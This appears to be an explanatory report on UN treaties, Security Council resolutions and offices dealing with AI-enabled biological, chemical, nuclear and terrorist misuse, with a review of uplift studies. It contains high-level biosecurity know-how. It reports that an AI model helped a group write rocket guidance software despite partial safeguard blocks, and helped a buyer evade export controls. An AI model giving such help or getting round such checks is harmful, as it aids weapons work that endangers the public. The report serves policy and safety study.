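# How the United Nations deals with AI-enabled biological, chemical, nuclear and terrorist misuse

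## The treaties, committees and offices involved

The AI-enabled misuse that UN bodies deal with in their work on weapons and terrorism is the use of an artificial intelligence system to make, obtain or use a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon, or to plan a terrorist attack. Diplomats group these weapons together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The user may be a government violating a treaty, but much of the worry concerns non-state actors, who are people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority, such as a terrorist cell, a cult or a lone chemist.

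No single UN body is responsible for this problem. Governments created treaties, committees and offices to deal with weapons and terrorism, most of them long before chatbots became a concern, and each covers part of the problem. In 2025 the General Assembly added a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which deal with AI in general. It is unclear whether the older arrangements or the newer ones can do more about misuse, and much depends on what each can compel governments to do.

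### Misuse and military AI

Armies also put AI into their own weapons, such as drones and software that picks targets for a missile battery. Diplomats discuss these military uses in separate negotiations about how a state may lawfully fight. Misuse involves acts that are normally forbidden already, and the worry is that AI makes them easier to carry out. For example, a laboratory that uses an AI model to work out how to produce a nerve agent for an attack is misusing AI, whether it belongs to a cult or an army.

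Misuse is harder to separate from military use in the case of nuclear weapons, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers. Using AI in one of those states' early-warning systems is military use, while using it to help a smuggler handle stolen uranium is misuse.

UN papers seldom separate military AI from the misuse of civilian AI. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a report on the experts who advise the Secretary-General, discusses AI mainly as something that changes warfare and strains the rules on sovereignty and the protection of civilians. The disarmament yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also covers the risk to international peace from the misuse of civilian AI. A search of disarmament papers for "artificial intelligence" will therefore find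 both subjects, often under one heading.

### Treaties with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. More than 190 states have joined, and each has promised never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members must declare certain chemicals and plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Any member may also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member, though none did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. The OPCW's members can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules, recommend joint measures against it and take the most serious cases to the UN. They have no power over individuals who use chemical weapons, and the treaty leaves it to each member to make that a crime under its own law.

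The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out nuclear inspections. It began work in 1957 under its own statute and has about 180 member states. Its checks, known as safeguards, are meant to show that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. States are obliged to accept them mainly under the NPT, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Inspectors' access depends on the agreement, and many states have signed an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find a state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

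The IAEA has less power to prevent theft of nuclear material than to act against states that divert it. It publishes security guidance and sends advisers to states that ask, but it cannot order a government to secure its material. A terrorist with an AI assistant would more likely exploit weak security, an area where the agency only advises.

Neither organization is a department of the UN. Each has its own members, budget and governing bodies, and an agreement with the UN on cooperation and reporting. The General Assembly can ask the OPCW to look into AI but cannot instruct it to.

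### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It had 189 members in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. CBW Events (2025), Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the convention's meetings, recorded Comoros and Kiribati as the latest to join, but UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* still shows both as non-members.

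The BWC was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). It has no dedicated organization and no inspectors. A small Implementation Support Unit inside UNODA runs the meetings and handles the paperwork. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with biological or chemical weapons, under a mechanism that dates from 1987. That mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it does not apply to a secret laboratory that has not yet harmed anyone.

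The BWC operates through meetings of its members rather than through an organization. Roughly every five years, members hold a review conference, where they agree on further understandings of what the treaty requires. The tenth is due in 2027. Between review conferences, they meet for three days a year. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) attributes this schedule to a decision of the 2022 review conference. That conference also set up a Working Group, which is still negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty.

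People often call the BWC weak for these reasons. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), agrees but adds that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to test because such weapons are also difficult to make. If that difficulty explains much of why they didn't spread further, a technology that makes them easier to produce matters more for this treaty than for one with inspectors.

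### The Security Council's two committees

Treaties bind only the states that join them, but Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all 193 UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council, which has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto, has used this power several times to impose general duties on every state in this field. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 matter most here because with each the Council also set up a committee of the same fifteen members to monitor how states carry it out.

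Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted on 28 September 2001, obliges all states to criminalise terrorist acts, suppress their financing, stop terrorists from crossing borders and prosecute those involved (Security Council Report, *Counter-Terrorism*, 2025). It also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC). Since 2004 the committee's expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), has assessed how far states comply. CTED needs a state's consent for this work and must keep parts of it confidential. In *Beyond Incremental Reform* (2026), Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues count both among the constraints that limit what CTED adds to accountability.

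Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to deny support to non-state actors seeking WMD, pass laws banning them from acquiring such weapons, and control related materials and exports. These duties apply whether or not the state has joined the BWC, the CWC or the NPT. The 1540 Committee's mandate runs until the end of November 2032.

The duties are binding, but the 1540 Committee has limited means of enforcing them. Its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) lists 185 states as having reported on their measures and eight as never having done so. The committee wrote to those eight again in September 2025. Over the preceding year, the committee and its experts visited four states, all by invitation, to help with voluntary national action plans. Neither the 1540 Committee nor the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) imposes penalties, so punishing a state would require a new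 Council decision.

### Offices that research and support

Four more bodies are often involved in this field but have no power to compel anyone. They have staff, and some have boards of trustees, but none has member states of its own.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is part of the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General. It dates from 1982. Izumi Nakamitsu heads it as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Its staff support disarmament meetings, including those of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the General Assembly's First Committee, which prepares the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament.

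The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT), which the General Assembly created in 2017, is separate from CTED, which answers to the Security Council and assesses states. UNOCT coordinates the many UN entities involved and helps governments build their capacities, working from the Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a non-binding text of 2006. It had received $402 million in contributions by May 2025 and had about 200 staff that September. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues argue that donor-funded training projects have crowded out its coordination work. Their report openly advocates the protection of human rights, but on this point they can cite the UN's internal auditors, who found that all five of the office's substantive units were running such projects.

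The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), in Turin, studies crime and criminal justice and has its origins in a 1965 resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, dates from 1980 and reports to the General Assembly each year under resolution 39/148 H (*Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, UNIDIR, 2025). The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees, and in 2026 it took note of UNIDIR's new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.

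UNIDIR's statute guarantees its autonomy, but governments provide most of its money. UNIDIR (2026) reported 44 donors for 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Having many donors makes it harder for any one of them to pressure the institute.

Both institutes may soon become part of other UN bodies. The United Nations' reform plan *Shifting Paradigms* (2025) proposes moving UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and UNIDIR into UNODA, while preserving the research independence of both. The UNICRI merger was still a proposal in the United Nations' May progress report, *UN80 Initiative* (2026). The language on UNIDIR has softened, with the institute offering in July 2026 closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA while keeping its autonomy.

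### Consensus, and which texts bind

A body works by consensus when it adopts a text only if no member formally objects, so any one state can block it. According to CBW Events, agreement is possible as long as every delegation thinks the gains outweigh the losses. The BWC Working Group operates by consensus, and so do the Security Council's committees, where even the ten members without a veto in the Council can block a text. The General Assembly, the OPCW and the IAEA prefer consensus but can vote when it fails. The Security Council itself needs nine votes and no veto to adopt a text.

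Much of the bargaining happens under a "silence procedure", in which the drafter circulates a text that stands unless someone objects before a deadline. In December 2025 the United States proposed renewing the mandate of the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) only until March 2028. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* note of 23 December 2025, thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected and asked for the usual four years, and the last one later sided with them. The Council then agreed unanimously to renew the mandate until 5 January 2029, a date nobody had asked for.

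What comes out of these rooms varies a great deal in authority. From strongest to weakest:

1. **Binding texts.** A treaty binds its members, and a Security Council decision binds every UN member.
2. **Texts that member states adopted without making them binding.** General Assembly resolutions belong here, with the guiding principles of the CTC and most of what a review conference issues (though its understandings can affect how lawyers read the treaty).
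3. **A statement or working paper by one state or a group of states.** It commits only its authors.
4. **A publication by a secretariat, an expert panel or an institute.** It commits no government at all.

The order reflects authority, not accuracy. A UNIDIR study may be far better evidence about AI than a minister's speech, but the minister's government can vote on decisions and can block those that require consensus.

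A Security Council resolution can contain both binding and non-binding language. The Council normally creates a duty when it "decides" that states shall do something, but not when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do it. Just Security's *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies* gives the example of resolution 1624 (2005) on incitement to terrorism. The powers were divided, so they settled for urging states to "prohibit by law" such incitement, avoided the word "criminalize", and did not adopt the text under Chapter VII of the Charter, the usual basis for compulsory measures. For new technologies, the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) has since relied on explicitly non-binding principles, on terrorists' use of drones in 2023 and on their use of new payment methods in 2025.

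Drafts are not ranked until they are adopted. By 18 August 2026, delegations in the BWC Working Group had formally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the wording of their draft report, but only *ad referendum*, which means that no state has to stand by that wording if they fail to agree on the whole report.

Official-looking pages can also mislead. UNODA's (2026) guide to the BWC includes a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the treaty's members. The UN's video record of the CTED vote, United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025), describes the renewal as "for one year", but the summary below gives the correct date, three years after the vote. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the BWC Working Group, opened its August session by warning that AI-designed viruses show that AI and biology are creating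 new security challenges. He was speaking as chair, so his warning does not commit any of the treaty's 189 members.

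## Deciding whether existing law covers AI-assisted weapons

New treaty wording, which governments have to negotiate, usually by consensus, can fill a gap in the law, but it can't supply the inspectors, money or political will needed to fix a gap in enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already has an enforcement gap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty, and that Russia has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. The accused governments dispute the facts rather than argue that the treaty allows biological weapons, and the treaty has no inspectors to check.

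Whether AI also exposes a legal gap depends on the exact wording of the treaties. A weapon designed with AI is an easy case, but the AI model itself and the help it gives are much harder to classify.

### The general-purpose criterion

The biological and chemical weapons treaties ban weapons by purpose, because any list of forbidden germs and poisons would have gone out of date as scientists found new ones. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, whether a substance counts as a weapon depends on what it is for, whether or not it appears on a list.

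In Article I of the BWC, members undertake never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax, while a government that stores tonnes of it with no medical use is in breach. The article also bans equipment and means of delivery, but only those designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

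Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", such as medicine, industry or protection against gas. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine only what members must declare and what inspectors may visit. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was on none of these lists, but it was still a chemical weapon under the treaty. Members added the Novichoks to the lists only afterwards.

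A virus or nerve agent designed by an AI model is therefore as illegal as any other if its maker means it as a weapon. BWC members have confirmed this reading of Article I several times. In the Review Conference's *Final Document* of 1996, they agreed that the article covers agents "artificially created or altered" and any applications of genome studies. The 2011 Review Conference added developments "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention", which is broad enough to include computer science. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that delegates again went through the treaty article by article but could not reach consensus. The agreed readings are all older than today's AI models, but none of them depends on how a weapon was developed.

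It is less clear how the treaties apply to the early stages of a weapons project. Neither defines "develop" or explicitly bans research. In February 2024, 38 people from 32 countries met in Trieste to rehearse the work of a scientific advisory body for the BWC. The InterAcademy Partnership's report of the meeting, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), points out that AI tools produce digital outputs, which take laboratories, equipment and skilled people to turn into biological material. A genome in a computer file is not yet a biological agent. If a government ordered the file as a step towards a weapon, most lawyers would probably call that development. A file that someone produced out of curiosity would be hard to bring under the article.

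### Transfer and assistance under the BWC

Article III of the BWC restricts transfers more broadly than assistance. Members promise not to transfer the items banned by Article I "to any recipient whatsoever", which would include a terrorist cell. They also promise not to assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire those items. A terrorist cell is none of these, so on a literal reading the ban on assistance doesn't cover helping one. Readers can easily miss this because the UN disarmament office's summary in *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the article as forbidding help to "anyone".

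The promise about transfers in Article III is also of little use here, because it covers only the items in Article I. Software could plausibly count only as "equipment", and the equipment must be designed for hostile use, which rules out a chatbot or a model for designing vaccines. The 2011 conference called more broadly for national export controls on "direct and indirect transfers relevant to the Convention", which could include software. But in its next paragraph it warned members not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials". Article X gives members a right to take part in such exchanges, so a government that blocked a useful biological model could expect complaints from states that wanted it.

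Article IV requires each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. A government must therefore stop private people, such as members of a cult, as well as its own army. However, the list of acts does not include assistance, and each government decides what is "necessary". The 2011 conference called for criminal laws that would apply, where possible, to a member's citizens abroad. Its other suggestions mostly concern laboratories, and include securing pathogens in storage and transit and training the people who handle them.

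### Wider wording in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention, closes the gap in the earlier treaty's Article III. Its Article I forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. Article VII requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and to enforce this through criminal law. Because a company is a legal person and the help need not be physical, a government must make it a crime for a software firm to help somebody produce nerve gas.

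These duties also cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things, because toxins count as toxic chemicals. Both treaties therefore cover a weapon based on ricin, the poison in castor beans. Only the BWC covers viruses and living bacteria.

### Resolution 1540 and "related materials"

The British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called resolution 1540 the only universal and legally binding instrument that obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, in her March 2026 statement to the Security Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. Datan (2005) observed in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution works without a definition of "terrorist". A non-state actor can be any "individual or entity" under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), so a company or a cult may count as one.

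The first three operative paragraphs of Security Council Resolution 1540 impose different duties on states. Paragraph 1 forbids them to give "any form of support" to non-state actors seeking the weapons. Paragraph 2 requires them to have "appropriate effective laws" against such attempts and against anyone who joins in as an accomplice, assists or provides finance. The word "assist" in paragraph 2 covers biological weapons, although it does not appear in Article IV of the BWC.

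Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over "related materials". The resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that meet two conditions:

- Relevant treaties or arrangements must cover the item, or it must be on a national control list.
- The item must be one that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery.

An AI model that helps to redesign viruses easily meets the second condition, because "could" applies regardless of what its maker intended. It meets the first only if a treaty, arrangement or national list covers it. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, keeps common lists of pathogens, biological equipment, and some related technology and software, but it exempts what is already in the public domain. Paragraph 6 calls on states to draw up control lists "when necessary" but does not require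 them to do so.

### The terrorism conventions

Several counter-terrorism treaties cover attacks with these weapons. They require members to criminalize certain acts and to prosecute or extradite suspects. The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 covers devices that release toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 covers people who possess radioactive material, or make a device from it, in order to kill, injure or cause serious damage.

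Both conventions cover people who contribute to a group's crime, but only if they do so intentionally and either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the offence. This test covers a programmer who tunes a model for a cell that has told him its plans, but not one who releases a model to the public.

Two transport treaties, the 2005 protocol to the convention on crimes at sea and the 2010 Beijing Convention on civil aviation, cover "software or related technology that significantly contributes to the design, manufacture or delivery" of a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They make it an offence to carry such software on a ship or an aircraft with the intention that someone will use it for that purpose. Diplomats had therefore considered dangerous software by 2005, but the rule they wrote applies to transporting it by ship or aircraft and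 does not cover downloads.

### An open-weight model that turns out to help

Suppose a company trains a model on viral genomes to help vaccine designers. In March it publishes the model as "open-weight", meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. In November government testers find that the model gives real help in making a virus more dangerous. By then a small cult in another country has downloaded it and begun laboratory work. The company did not know about the cult, and both countries belong to all the relevant treaties. Most real biological AI tools are also open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

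The cult's own country has the clearest duties. It must have laws against what the cult is doing, and it must enforce them. The position of the company's home state is much less definite:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does the company's knowledge or intent matter? | What the company's home state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC Article III | Member states | No, since the company is not a state | Nothing, since no government transferred a banned item |
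| BWC Article IV | Member states, each for places under its jurisdiction or control | The text is silent | Prevent weapons work at home; no clear duty about the cult abroad |
| CWC Articles I and VII | Member states, which must bind companies | The text is silent, so national criminal law decides | Nothing for a virus; for a toxin, make assistance a crime |
| Resolution 1540, paragraphs 1 and 2 | All UN members | "Accomplice" suggests knowledge; for "assist", national law decides | Give the cult no support; have and enforce laws against helping it |
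| Resolution 1540, paragraph 3 | All UN members | No | Control the model if a treaty, arrangement or national list covers it |
| Terrorist Bombings Convention | Member states, which must punish individuals | Yes: aim, or knowledge of the group's plan | Punish knowing helpers; the company is not one |
| Transport treaties of 2005 and 2010 | Member states, which must punish offenders | Yes: intent that someone will use it for a weapon | Nothing, since nobody shipped the model |

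None of these texts required the home state to have the model tested before March. The company had a peaceful purpose and no particular reason to suspect anyone, so it would be hard to call it an accomplice under most criminal codes.

The November finding changes what the company and the government know. If the company leaves the model online, a prosecutor could argue that it is now knowingly helping whoever misuses it. The argument is weak under the Terrorist Bombings Convention, which requires the helper to know what a particular group intends, not just that somebody might misuse the model. Resolution 1540 leaves countries free to adopt stricter laws on assistance, for example by punishing recklessness.

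The government's duty under Article IV of the BWC also becomes more pressing, because people in its own country can download the model too. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The judges added that they were not setting a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent, so the case is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, the home state would have to act from November. It could order the company to take the model down, warn other governments or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The treaty doesn't specify any of these measures, and an order to the company wouldn't affect copies that people have already made.

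### Whether the treaties already suffice

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, publishes work on both sides of this question. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the existing ban is enough because the BWC prohibits activities based on their purpose, whatever the technology. On this view, the treaty still covers AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons easier to build, because all of these end in somebody using a biological agent.

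That is correct about the weapon and the person who builds it. It does not settle how the law treats whoever supplied the model. Judging by purpose lets the treaty keep up with new science, but it would also clear a company that wanted to speed up vaccine research, however much its model helped the cult.

Some arguments that existing law does not cover these weapons fit the treaty text better than others. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) claim in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, which won a prize in an NTI competition, that new technology is outpacing the BWC's definition of a biological weapon and creating an "accountability vacuum". For weapons made from biological agents, this is hard to reconcile with Article I, which does not depend on technology.

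Giordano (2025) makes a better case in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an essay from the US National Defense University that gives his personal view. He argues that the BWC can condemn a malicious product while leaving the activities that made it possible untouched, and that sensitive capabilities now travel as sequence data, protocols and remote laboratory services. The wording of Article III supports this, since all of these can cross a border without anyone transferring an agent or a weapon. He also considers the risk from non-state actors under-governed because the BWC is a treaty between states, but this understates Article IV, which makes every member responsible for private weapons work on its territory. He acknowledges that resolution 1540 fills part of the gap but that countries apply it unevenly. This is a failure of enforcement. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*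 (2004), a Chatham House legal briefing from the year of the resolution, warned that the resolution's effect would depend largely on getting states everywhere to carry it out.

Others want to change resolution 1540 itself. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening it to cover AI explicitly, partly because it seems to her to exclude dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The resolution does limit "means of delivery" to systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons, but "related materials" can include dual-use technology because the test is what an item could be used for. The obstacle for an AI model is the condition about treaties and lists, which a government can remove by adding such models to its national control list. Paragraph 3 would then oblige the government to control them, without any negotiation in the Security Council.

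The resolution does not settle whether an entry on one country's control list creates duties for other countries, and a list that exempts published software would not cover the open-weight model. Some states would also object that the controls interfere with peaceful exchange, and could cite paragraph 5 of the resolution, which bars any reading that alters members' rights under the BWC, including those in Article X.

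The remaining legal gap is therefore fairly narrow. No international text discussed here requires governments to check a model before a well-meaning company publishes it, and the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on assistance is weaker than resolution 1540's. Whether the lack of a required check is a defect depends on how much such models help attackers and how much vaccine research would suffer if companies stopped publishing them.

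## Judging how far AI lowers the barriers

Checking models before publication is worthwhile only if the models help attackers. Researchers call that help "uplift", meaning the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other tools, such as an internet search, would give them. A figure for uplift means little unless it is clear who received the help, what the researchers compared it with and which part of the work they tested. Speakers who say only that AI "lowers the barriers" give none of these details.

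A weapons effort has roughly six stages. An attacker who fails at any of them has no usable weapon, so AI matters most if it helps at the stage that was stopping attackers.

| Stage | What it takes | Public evidence that AI has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone who wants to kill on a large scale | None that an AI system began a project; some suspects have consulted chatbots |
| Knowledge | Choosing a weapon and planning the work | Strong for biology problems on a computer |
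| Materials | Obtaining ingredients and equipment | Thin, and mostly about other goods |
| Hands-on skill | Making the plan work in a laboratory | Weak for 2025 models; no published trial of 2026 models |
| Production | Making enough and keeping it usable | None from the published trials, which stop earlier |
| Delivery | Getting the weapon to its victims | None for these weapons; one group used AI to write rocket software |

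There is little evidence about intent. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, an October 2026 article that takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. People who may already have the intent do consult chatbots. In 2025 Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about a toxin. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on Guardian reporting, adds that it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

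### Knowledge and planning

The evidence for uplift is strongest at this stage. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems. The test measured the model working alone, and a novice using it may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

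*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models, the systems behind chatbots, help novices solve biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices worked on eight sets of problems, all on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

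*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this result with much weaker findings from physical laboratories and concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. An attacker needs to do both, so the laboratory findings deserve at least as much attention.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The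 virus was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so the result does not show that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The language-model group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do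 with your hands better than text does.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model to estimate the effect on a "typical" one. They estimated that people succeed about 1.4 times as often with a language model as without one. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly range from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent.

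That estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the team added the analysis after finding that few people had finished. It also applies to a single task, so multiplying it across every step of a weapons project would be a mistake. The same model estimated a gain of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, again with an interval that includes no effect.

The models may still have helped, even though the trial found no significant difference. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. The actual rates were lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong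 records of prediction. These forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed, expecting 12 per cent without the models and 27 per cent with them.

### What newer models might change

The trial tested the best models available in mid-2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 as well for roughly the last two weeks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies were selling newer models. Any eight-week laboratory trial will have this problem, because developers release models faster than scientists can run a trial and analyse the results. The trial is good evidence of what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

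*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, suggests that better models could make a difference. In the original coding of one task, 56 people in the language-model group asked for the right materials but only 12 finished, which seemed to show that poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle. However, the notebooks showed that only 29 people had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 per cent.

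Much of the failure may therefore have come from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. This is a reason to expect more uplift in the next trial, but it is not a measurement of uplift. Some of the people with a bad plan might have failed in the lab even with a good plan.

Researchers disagree about how much attackers' inexperience protects against biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to such misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of them. They work for SecureBio, as does Rodriguez, and their article rests on their own years in laboratories rather than on an experiment. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, takes the other side in *AI让生物武器更易研发*,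 an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, where he distinguishes having the instructions from being able to carry them out. Both sides can cite the only large trial so far, in which more than half of the people without AI grew cells but very few completed the whole sequence.

No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. The closest is a small study that the AI developer Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The study covered only one virus, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant.

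Reflection also used a different baseline, comparing its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, a rival model that people could already download, to see what releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. A model can look harmless on that comparison and still give a novice much more help than the internet does.

### Materials, production and delivery

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to find both, and the experts in Lianhe Zaobao's article put the cost of equipment and materials at tens of thousands of dollars. Another obstacle is that many companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for. The United States has imposed new rules on such orders, which biosecurity experts received with "tempered praise", according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

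AI could weaken some of these controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included getting round the checks on DNA orders. The tests measured skill, and the agents did not obtain anything dangerous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes customers the company has banned from using its Claude models. One was a Russian buyer who used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong, hide who the goods were for and work out how to get round European export controls. The goods were sensors, solar cells and similar items, not ingredients for weapons of mass destruction, but the same help would be useful to someone buying laboratory equipment. Anthropic points out that each request looked mundane by itself.

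Anthropic's clearest example on delivery is also outside the WMD field. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. So AI has helped people who already had rockets and engineering experience to attempt something harder. The case provides no evidence about spreading a biological or chemical agent, which is a different technical problem.

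### AI-designed viral genomes

A chatbot could help someone copy a known virus. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text, raise the separate worry that someone might use them to design a new one. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became working viruses, and describes this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

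All sixteen were bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The work was far beyond a lone amateur. Specialists chose a small, well-understood virus as a template, made several hundred designs in a well-equipped laboratory and found that most did not work. They had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the models' training data, though no treaty required this.

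Frederico Meyer's August warning about AI-designed viruses therefore had experimental support. The experiment showed that a model can write a whole viral genome that functions, which was an open question until recently. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can design a virus that infects people, and that would probably be much harder.

### The developers' own thresholds

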